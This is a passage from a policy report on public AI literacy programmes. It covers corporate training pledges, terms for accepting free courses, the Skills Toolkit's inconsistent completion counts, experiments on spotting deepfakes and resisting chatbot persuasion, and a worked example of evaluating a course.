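| Anthropic | US$1 million for schools, and a free course for educators under an open licence | Three years for the money, no date for the course |
| Amazon | Train 4 million learners and help 10,000 educators teach AI | 2028 |
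| IBM | Train 2 million learners | 2028 |
| OpenAI | Certify 10 million workers | 2030 |

It is too early to judge whether the companies have kept most of these promises. OpenAI has launched courses, but these are only a start towards the 10 million certificates it pledged. The pledges by Code.org and Microsoft are now due, so a journalist or a member of Congress could ask both for results. The White House's list doesn't record progress, and each organisation chose its own unit of measurement, so the administration would struggle to produce a total even if every company reported.

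A few entries show how loose the definition of a pledge was. Charter Communications, a cable company, describes a plan to pay into investment accounts for its employees' children and does not mention AI. A bricklaying contractors' association offers software that assesses the walls students build. Cengage, a publisher, counts more than a million students as "reached" because its AI assistant will be available to them. Pearson promises vouchers for up to 250,000 teachers, and Meta promises that Pearson will train 250,000 teachers, who may be the same people.

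The list offers little to adults outside work. The most interesting offer for them came from a start-up, Arist, which promised to teach 5 million Americans over four years through text messages. This requires no app, laptop or internet connection, so it could reach people whom online courses miss. Arist also promised to teach 20 million more, but only if the other companies gave it free cloud and messaging credits, so 5 million is the figure worth checking.

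### Terms to set before accepting a free course

A government that pays nothing for a course cannot withhold payment if the course is poor, but it can attach conditions to other things suppliers want: a place on the official website, a government badge and the use of its name. A company that refuses the conditions can still offer the course on its own site, so the public loses very little.

The first condition should be that people with no financial link to the suppliers review the content. They would look for the practical skills in the Skills England benchmark and for what a company is least likely to include, such as choosing not to use AI. One review is not enough, because companies can easily change a course the week after it passes. Suppliers should have to report major changes, and reviewers should check each course again at least once a year. The CBI wants a UK AI literacy standard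 and a national board to oversee delivery, and either could be used for these reviews if teachers, consumer groups and unions were represented alongside employers.

Completion data should be public for every listed course, showing how many people started, how many finished, how long they took, and how many were the supplier's own staff. A company may reasonably not want rivals to see which of its courses are failing, but publishing the figures six months late would meet much of that concern. A supplier that still objects can give up the government's badge, and ministers should leave its unpublished numbers out of their totals.

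Avoiding lock-in takes several small rules. Each foundation course should include an exercise that learners can do with any chatbot, and the certificate should describe a skill without naming a product. Suppliers should use learners' details for marketing only with their agreement, give six months' notice before withdrawing a course, and license the general lessons openly so that a college can take them over. Anthropic has pledged a course under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse the material, so at least one AI company finds open licensing acceptable.

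Even with good terms, a government needs to fund its own core course. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, organised a letter to the government in July 2025 that asked for "accessible and independent materials" on AI, and Carmi and colleagues repeated the request after the hub expanded. The core course could be short, covering how AI systems learn and fail, when not to use them, how to avoid fraud, and people's rights when an organisation uses AI to make a decision about them. Learners could then take a company's course for whichever tool they use, and earn the government badge only by finishing both.

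Canada comes closest to this model. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches free AI training program targeting 1 million Canadians* (2026) describes courses for workers, students, educators and the general public that the federal government has commissioned from Amii, a research institute that does not sell a chatbot. Google's charitable arm supported Amii's earlier student programme, so the institute is not wholly separate from the industry. A ministry that wants full independence would have to publish who else funds its course writer and keep the final say over the text.

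A company can also fund a course that another organisation teaches. In November 2026 OpenAI gave £1 million to the King's Trust, a youth charity, to help up to 25,000 young people in Britain build AI skills over 18 months, with priority for those not in work or education. That is £40 each if the charity fills every place. The programme is part of a wider set of nationally recognised qualifications that the charity will launch. This arrangement gives the company less direct control over the teaching, but a charity hoping for another donation may still hesitate to criticise the company's products.

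Cost is a weak reason to leave the core to the suppliers. Finland took Elements of AI, an existing course, across the EU for less than €1.7 million. Writing and testing a new British course would cost more per language, but could plausibly be done for about £4.1 million, which is what the hub may have cost.

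## How to test whether a programme worked

The numbers a ministry can announce soon after a course opens will mostly count attendance, because a website records visitors automatically, while someone has to write a test to measure learning. To find out whether people learned anything from the course, the ministry has to compare those who took it with similar people who did not. Researchers have done this for several kinds of short AI lesson, and their results give ministries some idea of what to expect.

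### The ladder of measures

A ministry can measure a programme at five levels. Each level in the table costs more to measure than the one above it, but shows more directly whether the programme achieved its purpose.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can rise without anyone learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | People who saw the programme or could have used it | A university joins, and all its students count |
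| Registration | People who signed up | One person signs up for four courses |
| Completion | People who got to the end | Learners click through to get the certificate |
| Measured knowledge | Right answers on a test | Lessons rehearse the test questions |
| Behaviour | What people do when AI helps or misleads them | People take more care because they know researchers are watching |

A campaign could do well on all four indicators in the American awareness bill without anyone testing what the public understands.

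Even a proper test can overstate what a course achieved if the teachers write it. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) followed small groups of trainees, including US Navy personnel, through a course for AI users. The trainees improved on the quizzes at the end of each unit but not on two general tests of AI literacy. The general tests may have missed what the course taught, or the trainees may have learned little beyond the quiz answers. A ministry can guard against the second possibility by having someone other than the supplier write the test.

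Learners' ratings of their own progress cannot replace a test of what they know. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) evaluates one-off workshops in three schools, largely from pupils' own ratings of their knowledge and confidence. The researchers surveyed 205 pupils before the workshops and 163 afterwards. If the less interested pupils were the ones who missed the second survey, the average rating could have risen even if the workshops had taught nothing.

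### The UK Skills Toolkit

In April 2020, during the first Covid-19 lockdown, England's Department for Education launched the Skills Toolkit, a web page that linked to free digital and numeracy courses. Though not an AI programme, it worked much as the AI Skills Hub does now, by sending people to courses from companies such as Google and Microsoft and collecting the providers' figures. The platform cost £798,700 and its promotion cost £325,700, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Skills Toolkit* (2020).

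Registrations were unreliable from the start. People could use 39 of the 79 courses without registering, according to FE Week, and three of the providers used data on visits to their web pages to report how many people had started. The visits could come from anywhere in the world. Completions were no better defined, as Camden, in *Revealed*, showed by asking providers what they counted:

| Provider | What counted as a completion |
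|---|---|
| Corndel | Spending at least three minutes on one part of the course |
| Good Things Foundation | Clicking a button at the end of a resource |
| Learning Curve Group | Submitting assessments and scoring at least 75% |
| FutureLearn | Marking over 90% of the steps as done, attempting every test question and scoring over 70% |

The department added all of these together and reported 30,254 completions and 162,320 registrations by 24 January 2021. The three-minute rule, which sounds like the worst of the definitions, cannot have inflated the total by much on the Corndel course that Camden examined, because that course recorded only 178 completions. Corndel reported 9,975 registrations for the same course because it counted anyone who clicked on a single item.

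Ministers then quoted the figures in Parliament. In March 2021 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Use of unpublished data during Parliamentary Questions* criticised the department for twice giving Parliament unpublished numbers and for omitting caveats such as which countries they covered. The letter did not address the three-minute rule. FE Week reported that the department later added a note that a completion "may simply represent that a user has accessed learning material".

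An MP asked whether the toolkit had improved anyone's job prospects, digital skills or maths. The department's reply, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, gave 97,615 course starts, 16,219 completions and 1,100,260 page views. The department had no data on whether learners had improved because nobody had tested them.

The last published figures for the skills toolkit, for May 2022, were about 256,200 registrations and 51,700 completions (Camden, *Skills toolkit platform launched in lockdown is under review*). Based on the 2020 costs, the toolkit cost roughly £4 per registration and £22 per completion. The department then stopped publishing figures because providers were not sending complete data. Patel writes that the toolkit closed after two years, but it was still open and under review for some time after the figures stopped.

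Completion figures for the AI Skills Hub's parent programme also come from companies' own counts. Sue Pember of HOLEX told Patel that the lesson from the toolkit was that "take-up and outcomes matter more than headline registration numbers". A ministry can apply that lesson cheaply if, before the launch, it requires every supplier to count each person once and set the same short test at the end.

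### Spotting AI-generated faces and images

Deepfakes, realistic pictures or recordings made with AI, are convenient for testing whether teaching works because researchers know which items are real. Results range from scores no better than guessing to large gains.

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, gave people about five minutes of training. It pointed out typical flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that meets the face oddly, and then let them practise on up to 20 faces with feedback. In the test, half the faces were fake. Untrained people of ordinary ability found the fakes more convincing than real photographs and recognised only 31% of them as fake. A separately recruited group who had the training recognised 51%, about the same as they would have by guessing at random.

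Super-recognisers, who have an exceptional memory for faces, went from 41% to 64%. That result might be useful to a police force, but a public course mostly teaches people of ordinary ability.

A larger experiment compared five ways of teaching people to spot deepfakes. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or to no lesson. The pictures in the experiment included news-style scenes as well as portraits.

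| Lesson | Deepfakes correctly identified | Real pictures correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 84% |
| Written tips on common errors | 69% | 83% |
| The same tips with example pictures | 74% | 80% |
| A game of finding the errors | 66% | 81% |
| Practice with feedback, no tips | 60% | 84% |
| An explanation of how AI makes pictures | 64% | 84% |

Only the two sets of tips made people significantly better at spotting deepfakes than no lesson did. The explanation of how AI makes pictures did not, which is awkward for designers of literacy courses, since most courses start with how the technology works. But the explanation was only a paragraph long and did not connect the process to any visible mistake. The result suggests that people need to be shown how to use an explanation.

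The last column matters as much as the middle one, because a lesson that makes people suspicious of everything will help them catch more fakes but also lead them to reject more real pictures. The group that saw the tips with examples wrongly rejected slightly more real pictures than the group without a lesson, though the difference could be due to chance.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*. They trained 524 people on faces from one of five image generators, using either a general lesson or one written for that generator. For faces made with Stable Diffusion 3.5, the general lesson lowered people's accuracy on single pictures from 88% to 81%, because they began to reject real photographs. The specific lesson raised accuracy from 89% to 97%. For faces made through GPT-5, the specific lesson raised it from 82% to 94%, and the general lesson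 made almost no difference.

A public course cannot easily use that finding, because people who receive a suspicious picture seldom know which program made it. Guo and colleagues also accept that looking closely may not be enough as generators improve. None of these three experiments taught people to check who first published a picture.

### Resisting persuasion by AI

Chatbots can change people's opinions, so researchers have also tested whether teaching protects them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two randomised experiments with 3,208 Americans on the simplest kind of lesson, a warning. Each participant gave an opinion on a political topic, talked to a chatbot that the researchers had told to change it, and gave the opinion again. Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences explaining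 that people can instruct chatbots to persuade or manipulate, and that chatbots may present only one side.

The warning cut the change in opinion by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). The effect was small, about two points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots did not move people very far. The warning did not significantly change people's trust in AI generally. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue, in addition to warning them, did not add measurable protection.

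This is probably the best evidence so far for awareness campaigns as a form of teaching, since a few sentences would fit on a poster or a leaflet. But the participants read the warning immediately before the conversation, and someone who saw it on a poster may not remember it when a chatbot starts arguing about housing three months later. A regulator could require chatbots to show the warning on screen, which might be more reliable.

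A longer lesson also reduced persuasion in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 274 American adults either watched a video on the history of AI or spent about 15 minutes on a game in which they played a language model in training. Players predicted the next word, imitated model answers and learned to choose the replies that people prefer. A chatbot then asked participants in both groups to give to a charity, tried to get money out of them for no good reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

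People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of giving in. The 95% interval runs from 1% to 66%, so the true effect could be almost nothing. In the video group, 32% agreed to pay the chatbot that had no good reason to ask. If the average effect applied to that case, about 22% of the game's players would have agreed. Everyone knew that no real money would leave their accounts, so people might behave differently with an actual fraudster.

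Both experiments measured resistance to persuasion, which is not the same as good judgement. Orchinik and Rand chose political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so participants who changed their minds had not necessarily made a mistake. Fan and colleagues found that their game made people less likely to be persuaded across all three situations combined, including the appeal from a real charity. They acknowledge that it may also reduce beneficial persuasion, such as encouragement to exercise.

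Research on misinformation suggests that learning to recognise manipulation does not always make people better at judging what is true. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, in which showing people weakened examples of manipulation in advance helped them judge what to believe without making them distrust everything. But in five other studies with 7,286 participants, people who had learned to recognise emotional manipulation were no better at telling true from false unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Most of this research used posts and headlines, which are not interactive like chatbots.

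### A workshop in a French school

Most governments put their AI literacy money into schools, where experiments are hard to run because timetables decide who is taught with whom. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) therefore assigned whole classes to a workshop or a comparison group according to when the classes were free. Pupils aged 13 to 15 attended the two-hour workshop on how chatbots produce text, why they make mistakes and how to improve a request. Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a request for each problem, but left important information out of half of the requests.

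Pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete requests, compared with 67% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. Their answers were only slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3. Pupils' own ratings of their knowledge of and attitudes to AI were uncorrelated with their marks (0.01), which is a good reason not to evaluate a school programme by questionnaire.

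The workshop seems to have changed pupils' behaviour more than their achievement. The researchers did not measure science ability beforehand, so the classes may have differed in it. The comparison is also weaker because 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, leaving 76 in that group and 40 in the other. Clerc and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

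There is less evidence on teaching methods. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compared interactive lessons about AI with static pages, testing people's knowledge before and after. Both helped, and which helped more depended on the topic. A ministry with little money can reasonably start with static pages.

### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments ended the day they began. Fan and colleagues, Gray and colleagues, and Orchinik and Rand taught and tested people in a single session, and the French pupils took their test two days after the teaching. Two of the deepfake experiments included a later test, and their results seem to conflict.

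Geissler and colleagues retested people after two weeks with new pictures. The group that had studied the tips with examples identified 68% of the deepfakes, compared with 64% for people who had no lesson. The gain had shrunk from 13 points to about 5 and was no longer statistically significant, but with only about 130 people left in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

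Guo and colleagues retested 342 of their 524 participants after five months and found no significant fall in accuracy. This is much longer than two weeks, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because every participant had received training, with no untrained group for comparison. The formal retest also used the same pictures. Scores looked similar on a set of new pictures, but the researchers treat that result only as descriptive. People who remembered the lesson may also have been more willing to come back.

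The two experiments differ in teaching method as well as design. Guo and colleagues gave people a video and practice questions with an explanation after each answer, while the successful lessons in the other experiment were tips to read. Practice may make a lesson last, and a ministry could test this by giving all its learners the same text and half of them practice questions as well. Until somebody does, it would be prudent to assume that much of what people learn in a few minutes fades within weeks, and to budget for reminders.

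### When literacy and good use part company

One study gives officials reason to doubt that literacy programmes will widen adoption of AI. *Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that people with less objective knowledge of AI are more willing to use it, contrary to what most people expect. The paper attributes this to a sense of magic, because people who know little about AI are more likely to feel awe when it does something that seems to need a human being. The link between low literacy and willingness to use AI is weaker for tasks that do not seem to need one.

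The finding by Tully and colleagues conflicts with the Melbourne survey, in which people with more training and higher self-rated knowledge used AI more and trusted it more. Much of the difference may come from how knowledge was measured, since Tully and colleagues tested what people knew and the Melbourne team mostly asked people to rate their own knowledge.

The finding is also narrower than the original paper's title suggests. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the one study in the original paper that asked how often people had used five kinds of AI tool. People who knew less about AI tended to make more use of the less common tools that do not produce text. The reanalysis found no significant link for text tools such as chatbots after adjusting for age and other personal characteristics.

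Neither analysis shows what happens when people are taught, because both compare different people at one time. Tully and colleagues suggest to companies that explaining AI may reduce its appeal, and that keeping "an aura of magic" could help sales. This matters to a ministry because a company that supplies a free public course may have a commercial reason not to explain AI fully.

A second complication is that people can misjudge how well they perform with AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test using ChatGPT. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately.

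The literacy scores came from a questionnaire in which people rated themselves, so the link between literacy and overconfidence may partly reflect people overrating themselves on both measures. It does not establish that a course would make people overconfident, but it gives a ministry a reason to check. The ministry might find a pattern like the one in the deepfake experiment, where people who practised with feedback but had no tips reported the highest confidence of any group, 74 out of 100, and identified the fewest deepfakes, although neither difference from the untrained group was statistically significant.

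A ministry can check whether a course makes people overconfident by adding one question at the end of the test, asking how many answers they think they got right. It then compares these guesses with the scores, before and after the course. If scores rise by one point out of ten and guesses rise by three, the course has made learners more likely to trust themselves when they are wrong.

### An evaluation worked through with numbers

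Suppose 2,000 adults apply for a public AI course and the ministry draws lots to decide which 1,000 are offered it now and which 1,000 in six months. Just before the second group starts, everyone takes the same test. They read two chatbot answers about a health problem, one sound and one containing a dangerous error, and say what they would do next. They pass only if they respond sensibly to both, so someone who distrusts everything fails.

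The pass rate is 46% in the group offered the course and 40% in the group still waiting, a gain of 6 percentage points. Because a lottery decided who went first, the course is the only likely reason for a difference beyond chance.

The uncertainty due to chance can be estimated by multiplying each group's pass rate by its failure rate and dividing by the number of people in the group. That gives 0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 1,000 and 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 1,000. The square root of their sum is the standard error, about 0.022, or 2.2 points. The 95% interval extends roughly twice that on either side of the gain, from about 2 to 10 points. The course almost certainly had some effect, but that effect could be trivial or large.

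Canada is spending C$12 per person reached. The ministry therefore pays C$1,200 to reach 100 people and get 6 more who understand, or C$200 for each of those 6. The table shows how that figure changes.

| Situation | Cost per person | Gain | Cost per additional person who understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result as measured | C$12 | 6 points | C$200 |
| Top of the interval | C$12 | 10.3 points | About C$120 |
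| Bottom of the interval | C$12 | 1.7 points | About C$700 |
| Half the gain fades | C$12 | 3 points | C$400 |
| Six-point gain among finishers only, one in ten finishing | C$124 | 6 points | About C$2,070 |

The last row is easy to misread. The C$12 covers everyone the programme reached, including those who never opened the first lesson, so the ministry must compare it with the results of everyone it offered the course to. Counting only the people who finished would raise the cost per head to C$124. It would also make the comparison unfair, because people who finish courses tend to be keener and better educated than those who drop out.

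Whether C$200 per additional person who understands is good value depends on the losses they avoid as a result. If one in five of them avoids losing C$1,000 to a fraud, the course has paid for itself. A library session that costs C$13 per person in staff time would be better value than the online course if it raised the pass rate by 12 points, because each additional pass would cost about C$110.

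Most announcements understate the importance of trial size. With 1,000 people in each group, a real gain of six points will be statistically significant nearly four times in five. To detect a three-point gain as reliably, the ministry would need about 4,200 in each group. If it had to assign library groups of 12 at random instead of individuals, it would need more people, because members of a group tend to resemble each other. With a modest resemblance (a correlation of 0.05), it would need 1,550 people in each group instead of 1,000. And if three in ten people were likely to drop out before the final test, it would have to start with over 1,400 to end with 1,000.

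All of this would cost little compared with a national programme. At C$20 per interview, testing 2,000 people twice would cost C$80,000, or 0.6% of Canada's C$13 million. Canada also plans to release its public course through community organisations first, which would make the lottery easy to run because not every organisation can start on the same day.

### What the experiments leave untested

These studies did not test the people public programmes most need to reach. The experiments on deepfakes and persuasion recruited adults through paid online panels, so every participant could already use a computer. Gray and colleagues excluded anyone over 60, and fewer than one in five of Geissler and colleagues' participants were 55 or older. A lesson that works in five minutes for a practised survey-taker may take an hour for someone who has never used a chatbot, or may not work at all.

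These experiments also tested a narrow set of tasks. None taught people to question a chatbot's medical advice and then checked what they did about their symptoms. None followed people's bank accounts to see whether they lost less to fraud, and none taught the risks that school and workplace standards leave out, such as losing control of advanced AI. A ministry can learn very little about any of these from evidence that a lesson helps people spot fake faces.

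The largest gap in the evidence concerns the democratic argument for public education, which is that people who understand AI will take a better-informed part in decisions about it. These experiments all measured individuals in short sessions, and none measured whether a national programme changed public debate or policy. Testing that would be much harder, because a country has only one government, and so no comparison group, and AI policy changes for many reasons while a course is running.

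A trial could still answer part of the question. A ministry could invite everyone in its lottery to comment on a real AI consultation, then have officials judge the comments without knowing who took the course. But few people write to governments. With 1,000 people in each group, if 2% of the waiting group and 3% of those offered the course sent a comment, that would be 20 people against 30, which could easily be chance. To detect such a difference reliably, the trial would need about 3,800 people in each group, which is a small number for a programme that aims to reach a million.
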